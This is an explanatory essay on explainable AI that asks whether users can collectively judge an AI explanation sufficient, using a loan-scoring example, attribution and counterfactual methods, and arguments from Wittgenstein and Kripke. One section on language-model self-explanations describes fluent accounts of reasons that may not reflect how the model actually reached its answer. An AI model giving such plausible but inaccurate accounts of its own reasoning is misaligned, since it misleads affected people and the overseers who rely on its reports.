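# Can users collectively judge that an AI explanation is sufficient?

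## What does it mean for an AI explanation to be sufficient?

An AI explanation is information that a person receives about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how the system works in general. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI, and it is older than the systems it now studies. In the early 1970s, MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems learn from data instead. A neural network can hold millions of interlinked variables whose values no programmer chose, and even specialists cannot tell from those values why the network produced an output. Banks, hospitals and public agencies still use such systems, and the people who receive the outputs want to know the reasons for them.

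Researchers have produced many ways of explaining AI systems, but no settled test of when an explanation is good enough. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, complain that the field has no common definition of an explanation and no shared metrics or benchmarks for success. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, likewise find no clear definition of a valid explanation outside of logical proof. A workable starting point is to call an explanation sufficient when it is good enough for a specified person to do a specified task. The condition it must meet is called a criterion.

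### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 2 × income (in €10,000) − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

The lender accepts applications that score 6 or more. One applicant earns €40,000 a year, has missed two payments on earlier debts and has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

Four roles matter in a case like this. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom the system decides or advises. The loan officer who reads the score is a user, since he works with the system's outputs. An auditor is someone outside the provider who checks the system or its explanations against stated criteria, for example an inspector looking for discrimination. The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and it usually supplies the explanations as well. (If the lender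 bought the system from a software company, the company is the provider, and EU law calls the lender the deployer.)

The formula is an explanation of how the system works in general. Many XAI methods instead produce a local explanation, which covers one output and holds for that case and some range of similar cases. Feature attribution, a popular kind, gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that each share depends on comparing the input's value with another value it might have had, which they call a baseline. For a simple weighted sum, they consider the average a reasonable baseline. Suppose applicants on average earn €40,000, have missed 0.5 payments and have lived at the same address for three years, which gives a score of 9.5. The attribution for each input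 is then its weight multiplied by the applicant's value minus the average, or β(x − μ) in the notation of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 2 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Years at address | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The attributions add up to −6.5, which is her score of 3 minus the average score of 9.5. If the baseline were zero for every input, the same formula would give her attributions of 8, −6 and 1, and income would look like the most important input instead of an irrelevant one. Models that are not simple sums need a longer calculation, usually the Shapley value from game theory. The analyst adds an input to every possible combination of the other inputs, records how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average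 of the changes. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so analysts usually estimate the result.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced the idea to the debate on automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a person who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant above could have had one fewer missed payment, an income of €55,000, or four years at her address. Any one of these changes would bring her score to exactly 6, and she would get the loan. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals because the smallest change is not always one the person can make.

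Language models have added another type of explanation, the self-explanation, which is the model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. If the lender replaced its formula with a language model, the refusal could come with a fluent paragraph of reasons that might have nothing to do with why the model refused.

### What serves whom

Wachter and colleagues list three things an affected person may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a different one. The counterfactual about missed payments is a good basis for contesting. If one of the two missed payments is a bookkeeping error, the applicant now knows that correcting it would get her the loan. The counterfactual is less useful as advice because she cannot go back and pay on time. For advice, she needs the counterfactuals about income and address. The attributions are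 poor for both purposes. She would learn that missed payments counted most against her, but not that removing one would be enough, and the zero beside income suggests that earning more would not help, although earning €15,000 more would get her the loan.

The loan officer, who has to decide whether to follow the score, learns more from the attributions. They compare this applicant with the usual one and show him which record to check first. They also show that she lost two points for her short stay at her current address, and he may know that she moved for a better job. The single counterfactual about missed payments doesn't mention the short stay.

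Neither explanation helps the auditor, because discrimination concerns how the system treats groups, and a single refusal can't show that. Years at address might well be a proxy for nationality, because recent immigrants have short address histories. To find out, the auditor needs the formula and a record of decisions and repayments across many applicants. Wachter and colleagues, who propose counterfactual explanations, acknowledge that these do not supply the statistical evidence needed to judge fairness or racial bias.

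Attributions can even mislead an auditor. Chen and colleagues work through a model with gender among its inputs and a baseline of zero. A man's gender receives an attribution of zero if the programmer codes male as 0 and −10 if the programmer codes male as 1, although the two models are equivalent. They also describe a common variant of the method that spreads credit among correlated inputs, including inputs the model does not directly use, so an auditor could conclude that a formula uses nationality when it does not. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes from similar difficulties that an outsider can deduce nothing tangible from current local explanations of this kind unless the developer asserts that the decision function is simple or that the explanation is stable across nearby cases. The loan attributions can be interpreted because everyone knows that the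 formula is a plain sum.

*GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for XAI methods, draws the same distinction between developers, domain experts and affected users. It adds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. These lists of needs come largely from reasoning about roles, so evidence is needed to establish whether real users and auditors apply different criteria.

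### Faithful and plausible

So far every explanation of the refusal has been true. Now suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years. This is false, because one more year would have raised her score only to 4, but it sounds sensible because lenders like stability.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the system reached its output. The lender's letter is plausible but unfaithful, while a printout of the scoring software would be faithful but convince hardly anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the accompanying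 explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. In the *TED* approach of Hind and colleagues, an expert labels each training case with a decision and a reason, such as "insufficient salary", and the system learns to predict both. The reasons therefore use terms that the expert's audience understands, and the developers can measure how often the system predicts the reason the expert would have given. Agreement with the expert is not evidence that the system reached its decision the way the expert did.

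Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can see the difference by looking, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can judge only whether the explanation is convincing. This claim is too strong for the loan formula, which anyone can check by hand, but it is reasonable for a neural network. Researchers test explanations of neural networks indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, these tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

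The difficulty is clearest with self-explanations. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge them highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness, partly because a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a language model would behave more accurately when they were given its self-explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that self-explanations carry some information about how a model behaves. These results are averages, though, and an applicant with one letter cannot tell whether the explanation in it is one of the informative ones.

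### Three senses of "sufficient"

"Sufficient" has a narrower technical meaning in this literature than in everyday use. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of a person's characteristics that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other characteristics. In its example of a college admissions rule, Greg has passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam and the earlier application together guarantee his admission, and so do the exam and the work experience, so his admission has two sufficient reasons. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to inputs that take more than two values.

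In the loan case, anyone with an income of €30,000 and no missed payments scores at least 6 however recently they moved, so those two facts are a sufficient reason for accepting them. For the refused applicant, the only sufficient reason is all three of her inputs together (an income of €40,000, two missed payments and one year at her address), because each input has some value that would get her the loan if the other two stayed the same. This explanation is logically sufficient, but she could do nothing with it because it only repeats what she wrote on her application form.

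A true and logically sufficient reason can also leave an auditor unaware of other factors in the decision rule. Darwiche and Hirth describe another admissions rule under which coming from a rich hometown can also help. Susan is admitted after passing the exam, and she has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. "She passed the exam and has high grades" is a sufficient reason for admitting her, and so is "she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown". If the college gives only the first reason, the auditor won't learn from it that hometown can decide other applicants' cases. The auditor could learn this from the full set of sufficient reasons, which Darwiche and Hirth combine into the "complete reason".

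In ordinary speech, people more often use "sufficient" to mean that an explanation has enough detail. Gilpin and colleagues call this elaborateness, and contrast a doctor who only tells a patient that her diagnosis looks similar to another one with a doctor who explains why. Hind and colleagues ask that an explanation be no more or less complex than its reader can handle, so an equation may suit a statistician but not other readers. How much detail is enough therefore depends on the reader. The refused applicant needs more than "your credit history", but the lender's complete training data would be too much for her, though perhaps about right for the auditor.

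The amount depends on what the explanation is for, which is the third sense of sufficiency, enough for a purpose. Besold and Uckelman (2018) base their account on this sense in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, and they too begin with a loan. In their view, a bank that answers "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" has given a reason for the refusal but has usually explained nothing, like a parent who tells a child "because I said so". They hold that a reason counts as an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question, enables the person who asked to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They leave open how close to the truth it must be.

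Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the system relied on. The explanation is sufficient for catching wrong answers but worthless for learning why the system answered as it did. Herrewijnen and colleagues are stricter than Besold and Uckelman. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and add that a faithful one may still be too technical to act on. The punctuation example counts against their first claim if the user only has to accept or reject an answer, but supports it if the user wants to change something, as the refused applicant does. Following an unfaithful explanation,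 she would wait a year at her address and apply again, only to be refused for the same undisclosed reason.

Sufficiency for a purpose is therefore the sense to use for practical questions, and the purpose determines which of the other senses also matter. An auditor who wants to know whether hometown ever decides a case needs a logically complete explanation. An applicant who wants to know what to do next needs one or two short, true sentences. Laws use their own wording, such as "meaningful information" in the EU's data protection regulation.

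### Two verdicts

Someone who sees an AI output with an explanation can judge whether the system behaves as expected and whether the explanation is as expected. The loan case shows that either expectation can be met without the other, though the two judgements are easy to confuse.

Suppose the lender's credit policy sets the penalty for a missed payment at 1 point, but a programmer typed 3 by mistake. Under the policy, the applicant would have scored 7 and got her loan. The attribution of −4.5 for missed payments still accurately explains what the faulty software did. Now suppose the penalty of 3 is correct, but the lender sends the letter about two years at the same address. That explanation is false, even though the system did what the lender intended.

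Gilpin and colleagues give a medical example of the first situation. A map of the image regions behind a cancer diagnosis highlights the name of the hospital printed on the scan. The explanation is faithful to the model, which has learned to rely on something medically irrelevant. A doctor might well rate that explanation poorly because a hospital's name is not a medical reason for a diagnosis, even though the explanation exposed the model's fault.

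People seem to apply both standards at once. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, reports that people judged explanations against both the classifier's procedure and the review itself. It proposes two corresponding measures of adequacy. Model-fit is how well the explanation makes the system's procedure intelligible and checkable, and world-fit is how well it ties the decision to evidence that people in the field would recognise. The hospital's name, given as an explanation, has good model-fit but very poor world-fit. Both measures describe the explanation, so they do not map exactly onto the two verdicts, but good model-fit with poor world-fit strongly suggests that the system is at fault. A panel asked only whether the explanation is good cannot record that finding.

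### Private verdicts and a collective one

Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can determine on another person's behalf whether something explains, because an explanation has to fit what that person already knows and wants. If they are right, a lender that surveyed a thousand refused applicants would collect a thousand separate judgments, each about whether the explanation was sufficient for that applicant. One applicant's "yes, now I understand" would not show that the explanation was sufficient for the next, who may have had a different purpose in mind.

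A collective verdict would add a common criterion, because the people involved would have to agree on whom the explanation is for and what it should allow that person to do. They might agree, for instance, that any refused applicant should be able to work out from the letter which change would bring acceptance. Such a verdict can cover people who have not applied yet, and it gives the lender a standard to meet and the auditor something to check. Hind and colleagues mention two somewhat similar practices. Mathematicians agree on rules of proof, so that anyone with the training can verify a result, while courts ask lay jurors to weigh informal arguments by intuition and experience. AI explanations have no counterpart to the rules of proof, so judging them is closer to what jurors do.

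People who judge together can also pool evidence that none of them has individually. The applicant with the false letter cannot test it alone. But suppose a second applicant has the same income and the same two missed payments, has lived at his address for two years, and was also refused. Each applicant might be satisfied with their own letter, but anyone who compares the two cases can see that the first letter is false.

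## Why should agreement among users be the test?

The two applicants who compared their letters were right that one letter was false, and would have been right even if every other applicant had disagreed. Pooling evidence is a good reason to judge together, but agreement then only helps people find out something that is true or false anyway. A stronger claim is that agreement among the people who receive an explanation is part of what makes it sufficient. Arguments for this claim come from the philosophy of language, the sociology of communication and political theory, and they support agreement about different things.

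### A criterion does not apply itself

Suppose a panel of applicants and loan officers adopts a written criterion that any applicant should be able to work out from the refusal letter which change would bring acceptance. The lender then writes to the applicant with the score of 3 that an income of €1 million would have been enough. This is true, since her score would have been 195. The letter meets the criterion as written, but the panel would certainly reject it. The panel could add that the change must be realistic. The lender could then tell her to stay at her address for three more years, which is realistic for someone who owns the house but not for a tenant whose landlord is selling it. The panel would now have to define "realistic", and the words of that definition will have doubtful cases too.

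The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that all rules have this problem. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) summarise his view as the claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They write about moral rules for machines, but their best example comes from American football. Players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field together. The rules didn't forbid this "flying wedge" or mention skill or flair, but the sport outlawed it because it was dangerous and dull to watch. Badea and Artus conclude that people interpret rules using values that the rules do not state. Similarly, the million-euro letter follows the rules as written, but the panel objects to it because its members share a sense of what refusal letters are for.

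In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein states the difficulty as a paradox. If every course of action can be made to fit a rule, then each can also be made to conflict with it, so the rule does not determine which actions are correct.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein turned the paradox into an example with numbers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because in the past she used the plus sign for a different function, called "quus":

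x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. He does not dispute that 68 and 57 make 125, or that she remembers her past sums perfectly.

She might answer that she learned a general procedure, such as combining two heaps and counting the result. But she has only counted finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" as well. She might also appeal to her dispositions, since she would always have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke has three replies. First, some numbers are too large for her brain or her lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers that large. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19,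 and if dispositions fixed meaning, 28 would be correct given what he means by the plus sign. Third, meaning plus determines what she ought to say, which her disposition to say something doesn't establish.

The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person alone makes "she means plus" true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, it replaces the question of what makes the sentence true with the questions of when people may justifiably say it and what use the practice has. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and when her mistakes look like mistakes in adding. The practice is useful at a grocer's, for example, where a customer who hands over a slip for five red apples gets them because he and the grocer apply "five", "red" and "apple" in the same way. A person who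 had lived alone since birth would have no one else's answers to check his own against. Whatever seemed right to him would be right, and Wittgenstein says of such a case that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

In the solution Kripke presents, correct use thus depends on a community. He set out the argument as it had struck him and endorsed neither the sceptic's case nor the solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

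### Checking an explanation on past cases

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network and offers the old formula as an explanation of how the network scores people. An auditor checks the formula against 10,000 past decisions and finds that it predicts every one. A rival explanation is identical, except that it gives no points for address to anyone who has lived at one address for more than 30 years. No applicant in the file had done so, so the rival explanation also predicts all 10,000 decisions.

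*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, using addition as one of its tests. The models were nearly perfect on numbers as long as those in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The explanation "it adds" would have passed any check that used only short numbers. The paper concludes that success on a finite set of cases does not establish which rule governs the rest. It studies models, but this conclusion also applies to explanations.

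Agreement doesn't solve this problem, though, because a thousand people could agree on the wrong explanation. The auditor can feed the network an invented applicant with 31 years at one address and read the score. Even if she never does, there is a fact about what the network would output. Simon Blackburn, one of Kripke's critics, makes a similar point about a glass, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian objects that people are unlike the glass, because a person would need a different brain to add numbers that are too long for her. The network is like the glass, since it can process the 31-year applicant without being changed.

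Kripke's argument has more force when applied to the words of the explanation. The formula takes off 3 points for each missed payment, but an applicant reading the letter may not know whether a payment that arrived a day late counts. Running the network can't settle this, because the network receives only the number of missed payments. Running it shows what happens when that number is 2 instead of 1, not how she should count her late payment. If the lender's clerk counts late payments as missed and the applicant takes "missed" to mean "never paid", they have understood different rules from the same sentence, and neither will notice until a late payment comes up. Only the way lenders and borrowers use the phrase, and correct each other's use of it, can determine which reading is right. If lenders and borrowers use it differently, the explanation is ambiguous, whatever the provider intended.

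If a programmer types a penalty of 3 where the lender's policy sets it at 1, nobody can tell from the code alone that this is a mistake. It is a mistake only by the standard of a policy that people have adopted and understand in roughly the same way.

Barman and colleagues also observe that people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct them, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. A panel that approves an explanation once and then disbands leaves the same kind of record. When the first late payment turns up, someone has to be available to say what the explanation meant.

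### Gavagai

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies Wittgenstein directly to AI explanations and counts himself among the pessimists. He borrows a second example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a speaker of an untranslated language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai" to a linguist. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in that position, and pointing does not settle which one the speaker means.

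Demichelis thinks an image classifier is in the linguist's position while it learns. If all the wolves in its training pictures stand in snow, it may attach the label "wolf" to the snow. Engineers then face the same problem when they try to work out what the label refers to.

Demichelis begins his argument against full explainability with why engineers use neural networks. Nobody could list the rules for recognising a cat, so engineers showed the network labelled examples. On Wittgenstein's account, words get their meaning from "language games", the situations in which people use them, and no further rule governs how to apply them. Someone who asks for the rule by which the network calls one picture a cat and another a dog is therefore asking for a rule that nobody put there. Methods that weigh pixels or words can supply clues. But Demichelis reserves "explainability" for an account as unambiguous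 as mathematics, and he holds that nobody can give such an account of these networks. He calls the partial accounts that remain "interpretations".

This is a fair argument against a complete account, but few people who receive explanations need one. "The label responds to snow" is only a partial interpretation, but a developer can learn from it that she needs to collect different photographs. She also has an advantage over the linguist, because she can paste a wolf onto a beach and see whether the label changes. Demichelis himself compares partial interpretations to maps, which are useful because they leave things out. His conclusion therefore rules out very little that the applicant, the loan officer or most auditors would want.

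His claim about evidence is more contentious. He notes that the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, two common feature attribution methods, both appeal to human judgement to show that their explanations are intelligible. He argues that nobody can formalise understanding, so one has to talk to people to learn whether they have understood, and only "their subjective sense of understanding can serve as evidence".

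That is a surprising conclusion to draw from Wittgenstein, who wrote that to understand a language is to be "master of a technique". An applicant who reads the false letter about two years at one address, and plans to apply again next year, may feel that she understands but lacks the technique. Another applicant feels unsure but correctly works out what score a friend with one missed payment would get. On Wittgenstein's view, the second has the better claim to understand. Experimenters can also test how often the feeling and the ability go together, which would be impossible if the feeling were the only evidence.

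Demichelis recommends involving users and affected people in audits and system design, but he does not make agreement among users the criterion of a good explanation. He wants them involved because they are sometimes best placed to notice faults or to say that an interpretation is missing, and because an explanation that suits one community may not suit another. His title suggests a further reason, though he does not state it. Teachers used to ask him what he didn't understand, and he could not answer because he would first have had to understand a little. An applicant in that position cannot tell the lender what is missing from her letter, but another member of a group might be able to.

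### Replying to an explanation

Some researchers treat explaining as a social practice in which the receiver takes an active part. The explainer watches for signs of understanding and adjusts, while the receiver's questions help determine what needs explaining. A loan applicant may begin by asking why the lender refused her and realise halfway through the conversation that she wants to know how the lender learned about an old debt. Nobody could have judged the explanation sufficient beforehand, because she did not yet know what she wanted to ask.

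*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) gives this idea a theoretical basis. Esposito follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom each person in a conversation makes their own sense of what the other has said and continues from there, rather than receiving the other's thought. People explain a decision by describing what they did in other words, so that the listener can carry on, without revealing their neurons or even all their thoughts. Esposito considers it a double standard to ask more of machines. In her view, a system can stay opaque and still explain itself, and an explanation succeeds if the partner "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate".

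A letter that gives "insufficient creditworthiness" as the reason would probably fail this test, since the applicant could do little except protest. A letter that mentions two missed payments would pass, because she could reply that one of them is a bookkeeping error. But the false letter about her address would pass too. She could reply that she had lived next door for a year before moving in, and the correspondence might go on for months without addressing the real reason for the refusal. Esposito accepts part of this, writing that a successful explanation shows only that users can make sense of what the machine communicates and does not ensure they will use it in the right way.

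In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that Esposito's theory explains how a machine's output can enter a conversation, but not why some ways of taking it up are correct and others are not. To explain this, he uses Robert Brandom's account of language as a practice in which people ask each other for reasons and keep track of each other's commitments. A language model does not take part in this practice, so only people can judge its outputs right or wrong and answer for them. Fenoglio makes this point about language models in general. For a self-explanation in a refusal letter, it would mean that the lender has to defend the reasons as its own when an applicant challenges them.

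Neither theory directly implies a collective verdict. Esposito expects each conversation to produce a different explanation, so success with one applicant is weak evidence of success with the next. The group matters because it is the source of the standards that both sides bring to the conversation. Esposito cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who sorted reasons into conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts, and held that the social setting determines which kind is appropriate. "It just wasn't your day" may console someone who lost a tennis match, but a borrower wouldn't accept it from a bank.

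### Power over a public

The political argument concerns power over people who cannot go elsewhere, such as the power of a public agency that scores people for benefits. Many political philosophers hold that such power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it to the people under it with reasons they could accept from their own points of view, a requirement called public justification. "The computer gave you 3 points" does not meet this requirement, but "People who have missed two payments default much more often" might, if it is true and the public regards the risk of default as a proper ground for refusal. An agency cannot meet the requirement if it cannot say on what grounds its system decides.

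Demichelis similarly calls it unacceptable, in a liberal society, not to try to interpret systems that lead to harmful discrimination. The argument is weaker for a private lender because the applicant can try another bank, though that option helps less if the other banks have bought the same system.

Public justification depends on what people could reasonably accept, whereas a survey measures what they do accept. Ninety per cent of applicants might be content with the address rule because they lose no points under it. If the other ten per cent are recent immigrants who lose points for no good reason, the majority's agreement does not justify the rule to them. Conversely, one applicant who rejects every reason he hears does not show that the rule is unjustified. Actual agreement is therefore evidence of public justification, and the evidence is stronger when those who lose most from the rule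 also agree.

The need for justification applies directly to the decision rule and only indirectly to the explanation. People who reject an accurate explanation may really be objecting to the rule, like the doctor who sees the hospital's name highlighted. The political argument still requires explanations to be accurate enough, and similar enough from one person to the next, for the public to assess the rule behind them. This conflicts with Esposito's hope that systems will fit each explanation to its audience. If each applicant's explanation is worded differently, applicants will find it much harder to discover that two letters contradict each other.

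### Communities that agree and are wrong

Blackburn turns Kripke's argument about the solitary person against the community. If whatever seems right to that person is right, the same is true of the community. The community's past uses of a word are also finite, so its members might all have been following a quus-like rule. With explanations this danger is ordinary, since everyone at a bank may agree that the network penalises risk when it actually penalises immigrants.

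A defender of Kripke can reply with a distinction from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The answer 125 is correct in arithmetic because it is the sum of 68 and 57, and correct in a second sense because people use the plus sign for addition. Agreement affects only the second sense, so the bank's staff cannot make their belief about the network true by sharing it. The reply does not answer Blackburn's objection where meaning itself is at issue, but that may be tolerable for refusal letters. If all lenders and borrowers take "missed payment" to include late ones, it is hard to see what else the phrase could mean in a letter between them.

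The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different charge, that the solution is incoherent. Under the solution, there are no facts about which rules people follow, yet people are to say that someone means plus only under certain conditions, which is itself a rule. Panels have a version of this problem. Suppose twelve people tick a box marked "sufficient", one because the applicant could use the letter to correct an error and another because its tone is respectful. Anyone who counts the ticks as agreement assumes that all twelve meant the same thing by the word, which agreement was supposed to establish. On George Wilson's more relaxed reading of Kripke, there are facts about meaning, but people settle them only over time. A standard for explanations could develop in that way, through decisions about particular letters. Critics reply that the same sceptical argument applies to Wilson's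 version.

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker deny that Wittgenstein held anything like Kripke's view. They think he meant the paradox to expose the mistake of equating understanding a rule with interpreting it. On their reading, no interpretation could fix how to apply a rule, since each would need another, so understanding a rule must consist in what people do. They add that a practice requires regular action on many occasions but does not require many people. If they are right, an auditor who applies a criterion consistently can apply it correctly without anyone's agreement.

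Agreement would still have a smaller role in that case. Refusal letters use ordinary words to address the public, and an auditor's private understanding of "realistic" does not help applicants who understand it differently. This defence does not depend on whose reading of Wittgenstein is correct, but it treats agreement as necessary for being understood rather than as the source of correctness.

### Success instead of assent

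The purpose-relative view is a more direct rival. Besold and Uckelman already require that an explanation enable the person who asked to act in a more informed way, and this requirement could easily be extended to make success at the task the whole test. A hundred refused loan applicants might receive a warm, clear letter that they all call sufficient, but eighty follow its advice, apply again and fail. Another hundred might receive a terse list of figures, complain about it, follow it and get their loans. Judged by assent, only the first letter is sufficient, but judged by success, only the second is. Few of the applicants would choose assent as the test once they knew the results.

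A different kind of proof would count under each view, and the false letter about two years at one address shows how much the choice of view matters.

| View | What would count as proof | The false letter |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's Wittgenstein | Users apply the explanation's words, and the word "sufficient", in the same way as each other | Passes for as long as they agree |
| Demichelis | The receiver has a sense of having understood | Passes if she feels that she understands |
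| Esposito | The receiver can respond, object or elaborate | Passes |
| Public justification | The people under the decision could accept the true reasons for it | Fails, because the reason is not the true one |
| Purpose-relative | The receiver succeeds at the stated task | Fails, because she would score only 4 next year |

Demichelis offers his condition as evidence of understanding, not as a full test of sufficiency, so his row is a reconstruction. Still, the false letter passes under all three views that rely on the receivers' own responses. Counting more of those responses would help only if some receivers could notice the falsehood.

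The purpose-relative view still requires agreement, because somebody has to choose the task. A lender might count how many applicants succeed the next time they apply, but an applicant who wanted a false record corrected would call that the wrong measure. Somebody also has to decide whether an 80% success rate is enough, and whether it matters if most of those who fail read the language poorly. Measuring success cannot settle these questions, and the people who will live with the decisions have a strong claim to a say in them. However, they may want different things from an explanation. If applicants want advice and loan officers want to know which record to check, a single panel has no common task to measure. The panel could set one criterion for each role, but then it is unclear why loan officers should vote on whether the applicants' letter is good enough.

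## Do users, auditors and developers apply the same criteria?

A separate criterion for each role makes sense only if the roles want different things from an explanation and people in the same role want roughly the same thing. Researchers have asked people in different roles what they value in an explanation, and have compared several people's judgments of the same explanation.

### What people say they want

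Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, compared experts' and ordinary users' views on twelve criteria from the literature. These included faithfulness, completeness (covering everything the system uses), comprehensibility, compactness and "translucence" (being open about the explanation's limits). Participants rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5 for several purposes, such as learning what a system can do, making a decision with its help, or auditing it.

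The first group was 35 experts on explainable AI, nearly all researchers. Each considered one of five applications, such as loan approval or medical diagnosis. The second group was 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. They considered a system that gives personal investment advice. Most knew little about explainable AI, so they first did a training exercise on each criterion, with film recommendations as the example.

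Both groups rated faithfulness highest on average (4.30 from experts and 4.38 from end users), and rated translucence and the communication of uncertainty nearly as high. Ratings for other criteria varied with the purpose. The table gives the experts' average first and the end users' second.

| Criterion | Learning what the system can do | Making a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.09 / 4.12 | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.54 / 4.78 |
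| Completeness | 3.23 / 3.69 | 3.11 / 3.59 | 4.37 / 4.19 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.20 / 4.28 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 3.49 / 3.72 |

Experts rated completeness lowest of the twelve criteria for making a decision and third highest for auditing. Similarly, the refused loan applicant needed a sentence or two, while her auditor needed the formula. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between AI applications, but with about seven experts per application, only a large difference would have been detectable.

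The two groups differed most clearly over personalisation, which experts ranked eleventh overall and end users eighth. When the purpose was to adjust how a system behaves, end users rated it 4.09 and experts 2.94. Liao and colleagues also report that experts cared more about interactivity, meaning being able to question the system, during a decision (4.29 against 3.81). They suggest that end users would rather receive a suitable explanation without having to ask. The evidence for this second difference is weaker, because the groups' average ratings for interactivity were close across the five purposes that both rated (4.03 and 3.91), and the gap between the groups did not vary significantly with the purpose.

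When the purpose was making a decision, end users in the survey also rated faithfulness 4.31 and compactness 2.84, the lowest of all twelve criteria. This counts against a common assumption, which Liao and colleagues make when they discuss earlier research, that a layperson making a decision may give up some faithfulness for a more compact explanation. The experts rated compactness higher, at 3.31, so they may overestimate how much other people want brevity. But end users may have rated compactness low because the survey didn't make them read long explanations.

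None of this is direct evidence about auditors. The ratings for auditing came from researchers and investors who imagined doing the job.

### What studies of users measure

Healthcare researchers have often gone further and shown people explanations from working systems. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examines 82 such studies and lists 38 properties, a few of which describe the user or the medical case instead of the explanation. Understanding appears in 33 studies, trust in about 30 and satisfaction in 11. Most teams wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused another team's questions, so two teams that both report good understanding may have asked about different things.

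Six studies measured what the review calls sufficiency. An explanation is sufficient in this sense if it includes all the reasons behind the output and those reasons are enough to make a decision. An explanation can meet one condition without the other, as in the loan case, where the applicant's only logically sufficient reason was a list of everything on her form.

Researchers rarely measure the criterion that people rank first. Eleven studies looked at whether the explanation was medically correct. The review lists only one that measured whether it accurately described the model's reasoning, and that study used a computed metric instead of asking users.

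People may also respond to criteria that they say are unimportant. Both groups in the 2022 survey put coherence, or fit with what the user already knows, near the bottom. But 25 healthcare studies examined whether an explanation contained what the user expected, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues linked this property to trust, confidence and perceived usefulness. The participants and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but a doctor could sincerely want the truth about a model and still rate explanations highest when they repeat her own view.

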